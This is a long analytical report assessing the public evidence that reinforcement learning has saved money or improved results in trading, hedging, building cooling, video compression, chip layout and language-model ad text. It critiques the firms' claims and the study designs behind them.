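Zakaria, Krauss and colleagues (2026) also report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimum Order Execution* that RL beat VWAP and even-paced strategies in experiments. Two of them work at the fund manager BlackRock. Huang's *Reinforcement Learning For Trade Execution*, written for the specialist firm Quantitative Brokers, relies on simulations too.

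### JPMorgan's LOXM and its currency cousin

JPMorgan's LOXM, which trades shares for clients, is the best-known live system. It learned from billions of historical and simulated trades. The bank planned to extend it worldwide after a successful European test, according to Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017).

In a conference talk covered by Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018), JPMorgan's Vaslav Glukhov said LOXM decides how much to offer, at what price and for how long. The bank trained it on simulated orders with simulated market impact. Glukhov also said the future of deep learning in electronic trading was "not self-evident" and the bank was moving cautiously.

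The evidence of a gain is JPMorgan's own statement, reported by the news site Pulse, that LOXM delivered significant savings in trials and far outperformed the bank's existing manual and automated methods. The bank gave no figure in basis points, and no outside party appears to have measured the savings. JPMorgan kept investing, which is weak evidence that it saw a benefit. Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* that their JPMorgan team was running the second generation of its RL engine for placing orders.

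JPMorgan's engineers also note that in some regions, a broker must be able to explain how an algorithm's actions produced the best possible result for the client, a constraint most recommendation systems don't face. A program that reconsiders its orders every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, compared with about 200 in a game of Go. The engineers therefore split the work between simpler policies, such as one for patient orders and one for urgent orders, and trained another policy to combine them.

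Being able to explain an algorithm seems to have mattered in JPMorgan's currency trading too. In 2019 the bank launched DNA, a tool that chose how to place currency orders with the least market impact. Markets Media's *JPMorgan readies next gen FX algos* quotes a JPMorgan executive as saying that the tool used RL to assess the choices on simulated data. WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank later withdrew DNA because of its complexity and problems interpreting the data, and turned to simpler models that are easier to explain to clients. DNA may still have saved money, but the bank couldn't have earned much from it if clients didn't trust it.

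### RBC's Aiden

RBC launched Aiden, a reinforcement learning system for executing orders, in October 2020 to trade US and Canadian shares, and later extended it to Europe and Latin America. *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, by the bank's research arm, RBC Borealis, describes the design. At each step, Aiden picks a level of urgency, from doing nothing to accepting the price on offer, and another program turns that choice into orders. Aiden bases the choice on several hundred inputs, and its reward depends on how its prices compare with the market's volume-weighted average price (VWAP). RBC trained it in a simulator based on past data, where several learners can compete with one another.

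A second version, released in 2022, aims for the price at the start of the order, a benchmark closer to implementation shortfall. In *RBC's Aiden VWAP*, RBC executive Hilton says that Aiden adapts to volatile markets without frequent manual recoding. That could save engineering time and trading costs, but Hilton gives no figure for either.

When RBC launched Aiden, it promised "measurable and explainable" results, according to Markets Media's *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform* (2020). Clients can measure Aiden's performance on their own orders, and some presumably have. The public evidence from outside the bank is an industry award, which does not measure Aiden's performance. RBC Capital Markets reported the award in *Award highlights innovative, collaborative approach to deliver a real-world AI solution*.

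### Nasdaq's waiting time

Nasdaq offers an order type called M-ELO, which trades at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Both sides must first wait a short time, which deters very fast traders who would profit from a price that is about to move. A longer wait gives more protection but misses more trades. According to *Nasdaq gets SEC nod for first exchange AI-driven order type*, the newer version uses RL to adjust the wait, previously fixed at 10 milliseconds, for each stock through the day.

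Nasdaq predicted in a press release, based on its own research, that its AI order type would raise fill rates by 20.3% and cut the price movement after a trade by 11.4% (Nasdaq, 2023). After the launch, chief executive Adena Friedman reported 20% more volume and 20% better fill rates (Basar, 2024, *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type*). The live gain in fill rates is close to the forecast, but Friedman gave no margin of error and didn't mention a control group, so other changes in the market could account for part of it.

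A better fill rate is an indirect measure of savings. Suppose half of a €1 million order used to trade at the midpoint and now 60% does. If trading the extra €100,000 elsewhere would have cost 2 basis points more, the trader saves €20, or 0.2 basis points on the whole order. Nasdaq charges a premium for the order type, so it earns more when volume rises, unless the volume came from its other products.

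More recent news about AI in trading is mostly about language models. *Next-gen FX* (Parsons, 2026) reports that banks are using them to answer requests for currency quotes and to analyse clients' trading. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders still do not expect autonomous trading agents soon, partly because of the risk that an agent goes rogue.

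### Deep hedging

A bank that sells a call option, the right to buy at a fixed price, loses money if the price rises. If the bank loses €500 on the option for each point a share index gains, it can offset the loss by buying enough of the index to gain €500 per point. After the index rises, the loss may grow to €550 per point, so the bank has to buy more, and every adjustment costs money. The textbook Black–Scholes formula assumes trading is free. Deep hedging trains a neural network on simulated or historical prices to choose the adjustments, taking trading costs into account.

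JPMorgan has used machine learning to hedge part of its book of ordinary index options. According to *JP Morgan turns to machine learning for options hedging*, the method could cut hedging costs by up to 80% for some derivatives, though this is the most it might save rather than a measured result. Hans Buehler, who led the work, said the real advantage was speed, which let the bank quote higher volumes. The extra business might be worth more than the savings on hedging, but the bank doesn't appear to have published a figure for either.

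JPMorgan began testing deep hedging in October 2021 on its own books of cliquets, complex options whose terms reset on fixed dates, according to *JP Morgan testing deep hedging of exotics*. *JP Morgan’s deep hedging reaches cliquets* reports that deep hedging later went live for cliquets on the Euro Stoxx index and continued after Buehler left.

Like Amazon's ordering system, the original deep hedging method learns without a value function, so whether it counts as RL is equally debatable. *JP Morgan quants are building deep hedging 2.0* describes a newer version that uses a Bellman method, as Lyft's one-step update does. The new version is meant to hedge any book of options, while the earlier engine had to learn one book at a time.

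Outside studies give mixed results. In *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained an RL hedger on simulated prices and tested it on S&P 500 data. It cut the spread of profits and losses by 59% compared with a basic hedge against index moves only, while a conventional hedge that also covers changes in volatility cut it by 52%. The RL hedger's spread was therefore about 15% smaller than the conventional hedge's, at nearly the same trading cost.

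*Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (2026) warns that many studies make the learned hedge look too good by comparing it with a formula that ignores trading costs or barely adjusts for them, even though cost-aware formulas exist. *Deep hedging strays when volatility gets rough* reports a study in which deep hedging did 30% worse than conventional hedging in the most realistic simulations.

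*What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) uses 2015–2023 data to backtest a learned hedge for a trader who owns call options and sells the index short to offset them. The learned hedge usually sold less of the index than the Black–Scholes hedge would, which the researchers link to the way option prices and volatility move with the index. But selling less also earns the trader more when the index rises, as it did in most of those years, so part of any extra profit may have come from a bet on the market.

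### Why profitable traders keep quiet

A trading profit can disappear once rivals know where it comes from. Suppose a program finds that a share tends to rise 8 basis points after a certain pattern, and trading on it costs 5 basis points. If rivals learn the pattern and buy first, the price may already be up 4 by the time the program buys, and the remaining 4 won't cover the cost. Publishing the profit would help rivals find its source, and publishing the method would reveal it.

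Firms also rarely report failures, because they gain nothing from doing so. One exception is Andriy Bukatar of the broker Cantor Fitzgerald, who said of the firm's attempts to use AI in its trading algorithms, "I don't think we were successful." WatersTechnology's *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* quotes the remark from a 2023 conference. The public record therefore leaves out both the best and the worst results, so it can't show how often RL makes money.

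### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

In the absence of live results, researchers who use RL to predict prices mostly offer backtests. Suppose a firm tests strategies that are all worthless, each with a true average return of zero and a standard deviation of 10% a year. It then reports the best one. If the strategies are independent, the winner will typically show these returns:

| Strategies tried | Best return on one year of data | Best yearly return on five years of data |
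|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 15% | 7% |
| 100 | 25% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 14% |

When many trading strategies with no real edge are compared, the winner's expected return next year is still zero, before trading costs. This is another case of the winner's curse, and in trading nearly all of the measured gain can be luck.

An RL project can easily reach 1,000 versions by combining five learning rates, five network sizes, four rewards and ten random starting points. These versions would resemble one another, so the best of them would look less spectacular than in the table, but it would still look better than it is. Keeping a final year of data untouched solves the problem only once, because a team that tests on that year, changes the program and tests again is selecting on that year too. Meta could rerun its experiments on new users, but a trading team has only one record of how markets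 behaved in 2020.

Live trading removes the selection problem but takes years to produce strong evidence. At the usual error rates, a strategy that truly earns 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10% needs about eight years of trading before its returns can be distinguished from luck. One that earns 5% with the same standard deviation needs about 31 years, and it would have to keep earning that return the whole time.

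### A test that brokers could run

Execution is much easier to test than prediction, because a large broker handles many similar orders. Suppose the cost of an order has a standard deviation of 50 basis points, and the broker wants to detect a saving of one basis point. The test would need about 39,000 orders in each group. A broker with 5,000 suitable orders a day could assign them at random to the old and new algorithms and finish in 16 trading days. It would have to stop the two algorithms from trading the same stock at the same time, because each would affect the prices the other gets.

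JPMorgan already makes a related comparison for currency clients. According to Euromoney's *The world's best bank for FX data and analytics*, it replays their orders every day under alternative settings and adjusts the results for market impact. This is a simulation run by the seller, and the adjustment comes from the bank's own cost model.

Clients are better placed to make an independent comparison. Some large investors use an "algo wheel", software that distributes similar orders among several brokers' algorithms, often at random, and then compares the costs. This is close to an A/B test, but investors usually keep the results private. Data firms could pool these results. *Best execution product of the year* (2026), a sponsored article, describes Tradefeedr, a platform that puts currency-trading data into a standard format. Without random assignment, though, a broker that receives harder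 orders would look worse than it is.

Regulators can require disclosure that clients can't. Before the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved Nasdaq's order type, the exchange listed the 142 categories of data its model uses and said it would regularly publish performance data and changes to the waiting time, according to the SEC (2023). Regulators could ask brokers for similar data on their learned algorithms, with costs measured in basis points against a benchmark the broker names in advance. Random assignment between the old and new algorithms would then make the evidence for trading as strong as the evidence from Meta's advertising tests, where Meta runs the auctions.

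## Has it saved energy, bandwidth or chip-design effort?

The best evidence comes from two cooling trials, each about three months long, that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a company that supplies building controls. RL cut the cooling plants' energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other. YouTube reports about 4% fewer bits on the part of its traffic where RL controls video compression. Google also uses RL to lay out parts of its chips, but it hasn't published how much that saves.

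Energy savings should be easier to measure than trading profit, because meters record energy use and a kilowatt-hour has a price. But most companies that report savings compare the new system with their own past energy use instead of running a controlled test.

### What the cooling controller sets

Many large buildings use chilled water for cooling. Chillers, which work like big refrigerators, cool the water, and cooling towers outside release the heat. A rule-based controller normally decides which machines run and gives each one a setpoint, a target such as water at 44°F.

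*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a system that took over most of the choices about how to run the cooling plants at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 sensor values and chose settings such as the chillers' water temperatures and the flow through the pumps. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

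The settings affect one another. If the cooling towers use 10 kW more, they supply colder water to the chillers, which may then use 25 kW less, saving 15 kW overall. The best balance shifts with the weather and the load. The old rules kept the towers' target water temperature fixed, while BCOOLER varied it and on average chose colder water. BCOOLER also learned to compensate for a faulty sensor inside one chiller, which read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main pipe. It set that chiller to 47°F to get the 45°F that the building allowed.

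### How predictions and their uncertainty limit it

The building managers and Trane gave BCOOLER two kinds of limit. Fifty-nine apply to the settings and are easy to enforce, because the software can discard any setting that breaks one. The other 24 apply to later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water that reaches the building, so BCOOLER has to predict whether a choice will break them.

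It does this with ten neural networks that have the same design but different random starting points. When the networks disagree, the prediction is less reliable. BCOOLER considers up to 100,000 combinations of settings at each step and keeps a combination only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

Here μ is the networks' average prediction for the reading being limited, σ is the standard deviation of their predictions, u is the limit, and α sets the size of the safety margin. BCOOLER used α = 1. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. A combination with an average prediction of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.3°F scores 44.9°F, so BCOOLER keeps it. Another has a lower average, 44.4°F, but a standard deviation of 0.8°F, so it scores 45.2°F and BCOOLER discards it.

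From the remaining combinations, BCOOLER normally picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding the spread. It would therefore pick an option at 300 kW with a spread of 10 over one at 295 kW with a spread of 25. In the 5% of decisions where it explores, a larger spread counts in an option's favour because the networks would learn more from trying it, so BCOOLER would pick the second option.

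The old controller stayed as the default. It took back control automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the permitted amount or found no acceptable settings. Staff on either side could also switch BCOOLER off, and a person at Trane had to switch it on again. BCOOLER sometimes found no acceptable settings because the limits contradicted one another. The managers had never had to write the limits down so exactly, and the team had to loosen several.

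### Why the old logs were little use

The rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much data as BCOOLER, but it nearly always chose the same settings. Networks trained on its logs learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load while ignoring the settings, so their predictions were accurate but useless for control. Luo and colleagues therefore trained the networks only on the data that BCOOLER produced while exploring. Meta had the same problem with its advertising bids and solved it by adding random noise to them.

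BCOOLER predicts energy use only 15 minutes ahead, or three decisions. Engineers wrote a rule to decide how many chillers to run, the choice with the longest-lasting effects, because a chiller mustn't switch on and off more than once every two hours. The method is therefore close to a bandit, and its savings are mostly evidence for trying different settings and measuring the results.

### The 9% and the 13%

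At each site, the two controllers ran on alternate days, so weather and weekly patterns of use were similar for both. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and building load, and compared the controllers only within each group.

BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Both controllers sometimes broke the sensor limits, at about the same rate. Trane had tuned the old controller before the trials, so the saving would probably be larger in a building with neglected controls.

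Luo and colleagues publish no margin of error. Over three months of alternation, each controller ran for about 45 days. If daily energy use varied by 10% after the adjustment for weather and load, then by the sample-size formula the trial could reliably detect a saving of about 6%, and both results would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If it varied by 20%, the smallest reliably detectable saving would be about 12%, and the 9% result would be doubtful.

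The saving grew during the trial. More training data may have helped, but the engineers also fixed software faults and the weather turned cooler. BCOOLER saved most on cool days with a low load and least on hot days with a high load, when the equipment runs near its limit and the controller has few options. Both trials took place between seasons, so their results may not represent a full year.

### From a percentage to a yearly bill

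Suppose a building's cooling plant uses 4 million kWh a year at €0.15 each, a bill of €600,000. A flat 13% saving would be worth €78,000. But if 60% of the energy goes on the summer months, and the saving falls to 6% in the heat, the sum looks different:

| Period | Cooling bill | Saving | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | €360,000 | 6% | €21,600 |
| Rest of the year | €240,000 | 13% | €31,200 |
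| Total | €600,000 | 8.8% | €52,800 |

That is less than the cost of one engineer, and the paper has 36 authors. Luo and colleagues say that no standard RL algorithm worked without major changes. The method could pay for itself only if the same software ran in many buildings with little extra work in each. They name this as a goal for future research.

### Does Google cool its data centres with RL?

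Google's data centres are probably the most cited example of RL in industry. The claim began with *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016), a post that never mentions reinforcement learning. It describes neural networks trained on past sensor data to predict a site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of its total energy use to the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out unsafe recommendations. The post's evidence is a chart of one typical day, in which the PUE falls when the recommendations are on and rises when they are off.

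The 40% cut applies to cooling energy, and the post equates it to a 15% cut in all the energy a site uses beyond its computers. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* puts Google's and Meta's PUE at around 1.1. At that level, a 15% cut in the overhead would lower PUE from 1.10 to 1.085, saving 1.4% of the site's total energy.

Google later let the software act without an operator. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that it sent new settings to several data centres every five minutes, and that the improvement grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. This post doesn't mention reinforcement learning either.

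Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, mention in passing that BCOOLER's core RL algorithm is similar to the one that controls cooling in Google's data centres, citing the 2018 post. Rawat still doesn't count Google's cooling as confirmed RL, because the public descriptions could equally fit predictive control, in which software forecasts the results of each option and picks the best. But that description also fits BCOOLER, so anyone who counts the Trane trials as RL should count the 2018 system too. The 2016 version is better described as prediction, with people making the decisions.

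The 30% saving is much weaker evidence than BCOOLER's 9% and 13%. Google compared the system with the sites' historical performance, measured as energy per unit of cooling. That measure allows for changes in load, but not for weather, new equipment or better maintenance. BCOOLER alternated days with a controller that Trane had just tuned, which may explain much of the difference between the results.

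Another Google team did call its work RL. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes software that set the fans and water valves on one server floor. The software made small random changes within a safe range for three hours, fitted a simple linear model to the results, and then recalculated the best settings every 30 seconds. Costs were 7% higher with a model trained on a week of the old controllers' logs, which was 56 times as much data.

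Lazic and colleagues ran the software for a day and compared it with a week of the old controllers. Cooling cost 6% less when the software had the same targets as the old controllers, and about 9% less when it controlled the air temperature at the servers directly. The old controllers were cheaper when the load was low and the incoming water was cold. The team acknowledges that a precise figure needs longer experiments.

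### Meta's fans

Meta's older data centres cool their servers with outside air, which large fans push through the building. Pushing less air saves electricity, and also saves water when the air needs cooling or humidifying, but too little air lets the servers overheat.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that sets the airflow. Engineers trained it in a physics-based simulator of the building so that its mistakes couldn't damage real servers. They started from a recorded situation, simulated many airflow settings, and trained the policy to imitate the best ones. Meta (2022) had checked the simulator against 24 randomly chosen days and found an average error of 1.3°F in the supply air temperature.

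Since 2021 the policy has controlled the airflow in one pilot region, where fan energy fell by 20% and water use by 4% on average. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of the air it moves, so moving about 7% less air would be enough to save 20% of the energy.

Meta measured these savings itself, and its post describes no control group. The figures also leave out the small fans inside the servers, which may run faster if the building supplies less air. Because the fans' electricity normally counts as part of the computers' energy use, the building would then look more efficient than it is. Meta kept air pressure and temperature within limits that should reduce this effect, but a full account would need the site's total energy use.

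According to Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), Meta has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres. The extension is a stronger sign of value than the pilot, since Meta is very unlikely to have extended a system that raised its bills or overheated its servers, but it doesn't show that the 20% held elsewhere.

The value of any such percentage depends on how much a site spends on cooling. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put cooling at 30–40% of a typical data centre's energy. At a PUE of 1.1 the share is far smaller. Two hypothetical sites each have 10 MW of computers and pay €80 per MWh. At the efficient site, cooling takes 70% of the overhead, in the middle of SemiAnalysis's range. At the typical site, the computers use 60% of all the energy and cooling uses 35%:

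| | Efficient site | Typical site |
|---|---|---|
| Power for cooling | 0.7 MW | 5.8 MW |
| Cooling bill per year | €0.49m | €4.1m |
| Value of a 10% saving | €49,000 | €409,000 |

The companies that have published the most about RL cooling run the kind of site where each percentage point is worth least, but they can still profit through scale. A company with 3,000 MW of computers at the efficient level would save about €15 million a year. The typical site has more to gain, but its owner may not have engineers who could build the system.

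### Chemical and gas plants

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has used RL in plants where a mistake can be dangerous. In early 2022, its software ran a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by heating them, for 35 days at a chemical plant in Japan that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Experienced operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't keep the liquid levels steady while making good use of waste heat. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in 2023, and Yokogawa reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control.

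In 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced a larger deployment at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers there manage acid gas removal, in which a chemical called amine absorbs the gases and steam cleans the amine for reuse. The companies reported that the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity.

All these figures come from the supplier and its customers, and none comes from a published controlled test. The baselines also differ. At ENEOS Materials, RL replaced manual valve control, so any good automatic controller might have achieved part of the 40% saving. That percentage applies to one column, and the money saved depends on the column's size. For example, a column that uses two tonnes of steam an hour for 8,000 hours a year, at €30 a tonne, has an annual steam bill of €480,000, and a 40% cut would save €192,000.

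The chemical plant ran the system for about a year before adopting it, which is better evidence of reliability than a three-month trial. It is weaker evidence of how much the system saved, because the plant was no longer running the old method alongside it.

### Fewer bits for the same video

A video encoder decides how strongly to compress each frame while keeping the whole video under a target size. These decisions are sequential because using too many bits on a quiet opening scene leaves too few for fast action later.

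In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) used MuZero, a DeepMind program that had learned to play chess and Go, to pick a compression level from 0 to 255 for each video frame. They found no fixed penalty for oversized files that suited every video, so MuZero competes against its own past results. Suppose its earlier attempts at a clip stayed within the target size and had an average quality of 42.0. A new attempt that stays within the target and scores 42.3 gets a reward of +1. An attempt that scores 43.0 but exceeds the target gets −1, because meeting the size target takes priority over quality.

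During training, the program simulates 200 possible continuations before each choice. That would be too slow in deployment, so the finished encoder uses only the trained network.

The researchers compared it with the standard controller in libvpx, the open-source software for the VP9 video format, on 3,062 five-second clips. The result depends on how they measured quality:

| Measure of quality | Change in bits at equal quality |
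|---|---|
| PSNR, which compares pixels | −6.28% |
| SSIM, which compares local patterns | −5.11% |
| VMAF, which aims to match viewers' judgement | −1.88% |

People usually quote the 6.28% saving, which is based on PSNR, the measure that the program was trained to improve. On the measure closest to what viewers see, the saving was less than a third as large. The learned encoder exceeded the target in 16% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard controller.

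DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% in live use on a portion of YouTube's traffic. The post doesn't name the measure of video quality, and the offline results show that the choice of measure could change the figure threefold. It also doesn't describe an experiment that randomly assigned viewers to one version or the other. The missing control group matters less here than in most of the cases above, because engineers can test an encoder by compressing the same video both ways and comparing the files.

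If a platform spends €50 million a year on storing and delivering the affected videos, 4% of that is €2 million. The real saving could be smaller, because video apps often switch to a sharper picture when the connection has spare capacity, which would leave the bandwidth bill almost unchanged.

In 2023 DeepMind extended the system to decide how to group frames. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports further savings from this but gives no figure.

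### Faster code from a one-time search

The same post describes AlphaDev, a system related to MuZero that searched for shorter sequences of machine instructions. It found new sorting routines, which Google added to the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools. The routines are 70% more efficient for short lists and about 1.7% more efficient for lists with over 250,000 items.

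The routines cost nothing extra to run, and most of the benefit goes to other companies that use the library. The benefit to each one may be modest. If a company spends €1 billion a year on computing and sorting large lists takes 2% of that, a 1.7% gain in sorting efficiency saves €340,000 a year. Google DeepMind gives no estimate of the total. It also reports up to 19% less underused hardware in Google's data centres, but that figure comes from experimental trials of a job scheduler.

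### AlphaChip's layouts

A block of a modern chip holds many large components, mostly memory, and millions of tiny logic cells. Someone has to decide where the large components go. A poor arrangement needs longer wires, which slow the chip and waste power.

AlphaChip, a Google system, places a chip's large components one at a time on an empty layout. After placing the last one, it receives a single reward based on estimates of wire length and crowding. A conventional program then places the small cells. In *Nature* in 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that the system took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who could need months. Google used AlphaChip's layouts in the next generation of its AI chips, called TPUs.

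Critics questioned the comparison. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of the method that Google hadn't released. In their tests, a commercial tool and an older search method, simulated annealing, often did better than Google's method. Simulated annealing tries random changes and keeps the improvements, but early on it also keeps some changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, added that outsiders couldn't reproduce the *Nature* results without Google's private data, and that the method had benefited from starting positions that a commercial tool supplied.

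In September 2023, *Nature* attached a note to the paper warning readers that its claims were in question. Kahng retracted a favourable commentary he had written for the journal in 2021. A year later, after a further review, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the original researchers.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied to the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed* in 2024. They argued that the San Diego team hadn't first trained the system on earlier chip blocks, as intended, and had used older chip technology and much less computing power. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

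The first objection is serious, since a system that learns from experience will do badly without any. But it also means outsiders can't settle the dispute, because few organisations own a large collection of modern chip blocks to train on, and those that do keep them private. The San Diego results are good evidence that a company without such a collection shouldn't expect AlphaChip to beat a commercial tool, but weaker evidence about how well it works inside Google.

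Google has kept using AlphaChip. DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaChip had laid out 10 blocks of one TPU and 25 blocks of a later one, Trillium. On Trillium, it said, AlphaChip's wires were on average 6.2% shorter than in the engineers' own layouts. Wire length is a proxy metric, and Google hasn't published how much less power the finished chips use or how many hours its engineers saved. The average may also cover only the blocks for which engineers chose AlphaChip's layout, which would leave out the blocks where the engineers did better.

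A flawed chip is expensive, so repeated use shows that Google's chip designers find the layouts good enough to manufacture. But a company may keep a tool because it is fast, was built in-house, or gives designers another option. Measuring a saving requires a comparison with the best alternative, such as a current commercial tool given the same number of hours.

The inputs to the following two estimates are invented because real figures are missing. If each of 25 blocks saved an engineer four weeks at €5,000 a week, the labour saving would be €500,000 per chip design. If shorter wires cut power use by 1% across a million chips that each draw 300 watts continuously, the electricity saving would be about €2.1 million a year at €80 per MWh. The electricity saving could easily be zero, because engineers adjust a layout many times before manufacture and might have reached the same power use from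 a different starting layout.

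## How much of the value of language models comes from reinforcement learning?

Language models are probably the most lucrative products that RL has helped to make, but their makers don't publish how much of the revenue depends on RL. The closest evidence comes from live tests of single features at Meta and Alibaba, where RL-trained models drew 2.5% to 17% more clicks than models with only supervised training. None of those tests compared the two kinds of model on revenue.

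### From imitation to reward

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. In the RL stage, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. For maths problems or programs with tests, software can check the result and supply the reward directly. Developers usually freeze the model after training, so it doesn't learn from customers until the next version.

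OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT in 2022. It trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on answers that hired staff had written, then applied RL using the staff's rankings of model answers. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the RL stage used less than 2% of the computing power needed to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year.

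By 2026, companies were also using RL on long tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained a model for programmers. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and pretrained it further on code. It then had the model attempt each coding task several times in copies of the editor's working environment, and rewarded code that was correct, short and well written. On hard tasks, the model may take hundreds of actions, such as reading files, editing them and running commands, before it gets a reward. This is a multi-step problem, unlike earlier RLHF, which was close to a bandit problem because it rewarded single chatbot answers.

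For the next version, Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks. Some of these tasks start by deleting a feature from a program that has many tests, so that software can check the result.

### Why can't anyone split the revenue between stages?

No company sells the same model with and without the RL stage, so sales figures can't show what RL adds.

The stages also depend on one another. *Vela* (2026) applied the same RL training to two versions of a model. The version that had first had supervised training on records of user behaviour scored 66.2 on the paper's benchmark, and the version without that stage scored 58.5. The first version had already scored above 58.5 before RL, so RL added less than 7.7 points to it, and RL alone did worse than supervised training alone.

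Cursor found a similar link with pretraining. Its engineers trained three versions of a smaller model with different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then ran identical RL on each. Versions that predicted code better before RL reached higher reward.

Suppose a coding model solves 30% of customers' tasks after pretraining, 45% with supervised training added, 40% with RL added instead, and 60% with both. RL adds 10 points to the pretrained model but 15 points to the supervised one. If rival models solve 50%, most customers would leave if the company dropped either stage. By that reasoning, almost all the revenue depends on RL and also on supervised training.

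A fair test would start with one pretrained model and train two versions with the same budget, one with RL and one with only supervised learning. The supervised version would have to learn from the same feedback, for example by imitating the answers that customers liked best. The company would then randomly assign customers to the two versions for several months and compare the revenue and serving costs of the two groups.

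### Meta's advertisement texts

Meta has run a large live test of this kind, though it measured clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that rewrites an advertiser's text. The advertiser chooses which versions to run, up to five in total, and Meta's systems favour the ones that perform best. The tool's first model, launched in November 2023, was a small Llama model trained to imitate a curated set of ads.

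The reward came from old campaigns in which advertisers had tried several texts with the same picture, title and audience. Meta turned these into about 7 million pairs and marked the text with the higher click-through rate as the better one. A reward model then learned to give each text a score r, so that the chance of text 1 beating text 2 is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A text that scores 0.3 higher than another should be preferred about 57% of the time. The reward model picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

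The RL stage trained the language model to maximise

$$r - \beta \times \text{drift} - \alpha \times \text{length}$$

where drift measures how far the model's writing has moved from that of the supervised model, and β and α set the size of the two penalties. Without the length penalty, the texts tended to grow too long. Even with both penalties, the reward kept rising after the texts had become repetitive or irrelevant. Meta therefore chose an earlier version, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small check by people.

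In a live test from 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to the RL model or to an improved version of the supervised one. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The RL model raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small. A simpler comparison of total clicks and views, without adjusting for the advertisers' past results, gave a gain of 13%.

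The RL model learned from millions of click results, while the supervised model only imitated curated examples, so the 6.7% gain reflects the value of both the click data and RL. Advertisers with the RL model also created 18.5% more variations, which gave Meta's systems more texts to choose from and may account for some of the extra clicks.

Jiang and colleagues at Meta used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. They also point out that the model learned from a single batch of past data and never from the results of its own ads.

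If an advertiser pays €10 for 1,000 views, it gets 31 clicks at about 32 cents each at the old click rate, and 33 at about 30 cents each at the new one. The advertiser gains if the extra visitors buy as often as the others. Meta's revenue stays the same unless the advertiser spends more, and the same applies to Pinterest's cheaper clicks.

### Alibaba's comparisons with supervised models

Alibaba ran a fairer comparison on advertised products' titles. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a model write five titles for each of 200,000 products. They showed these alongside the human-written titles for two weeks and kept the cases in which a generated title drew more clicks.

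They trained the model on these results with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better text in each pair relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues class DPO as off-policy RL, but the model doesn't write and test new texts during training, so DPO is a borderline case, like Amazon's ordering system.

Each method then wrote titles for a million other products, in another two-week test on 5% of traffic:

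| Method | Clicks compared with human titles |
|---|---|
| Simple instructions, no extra training | −9.83% |
| Imitating the style of a good title for a similar product | −0.6% |
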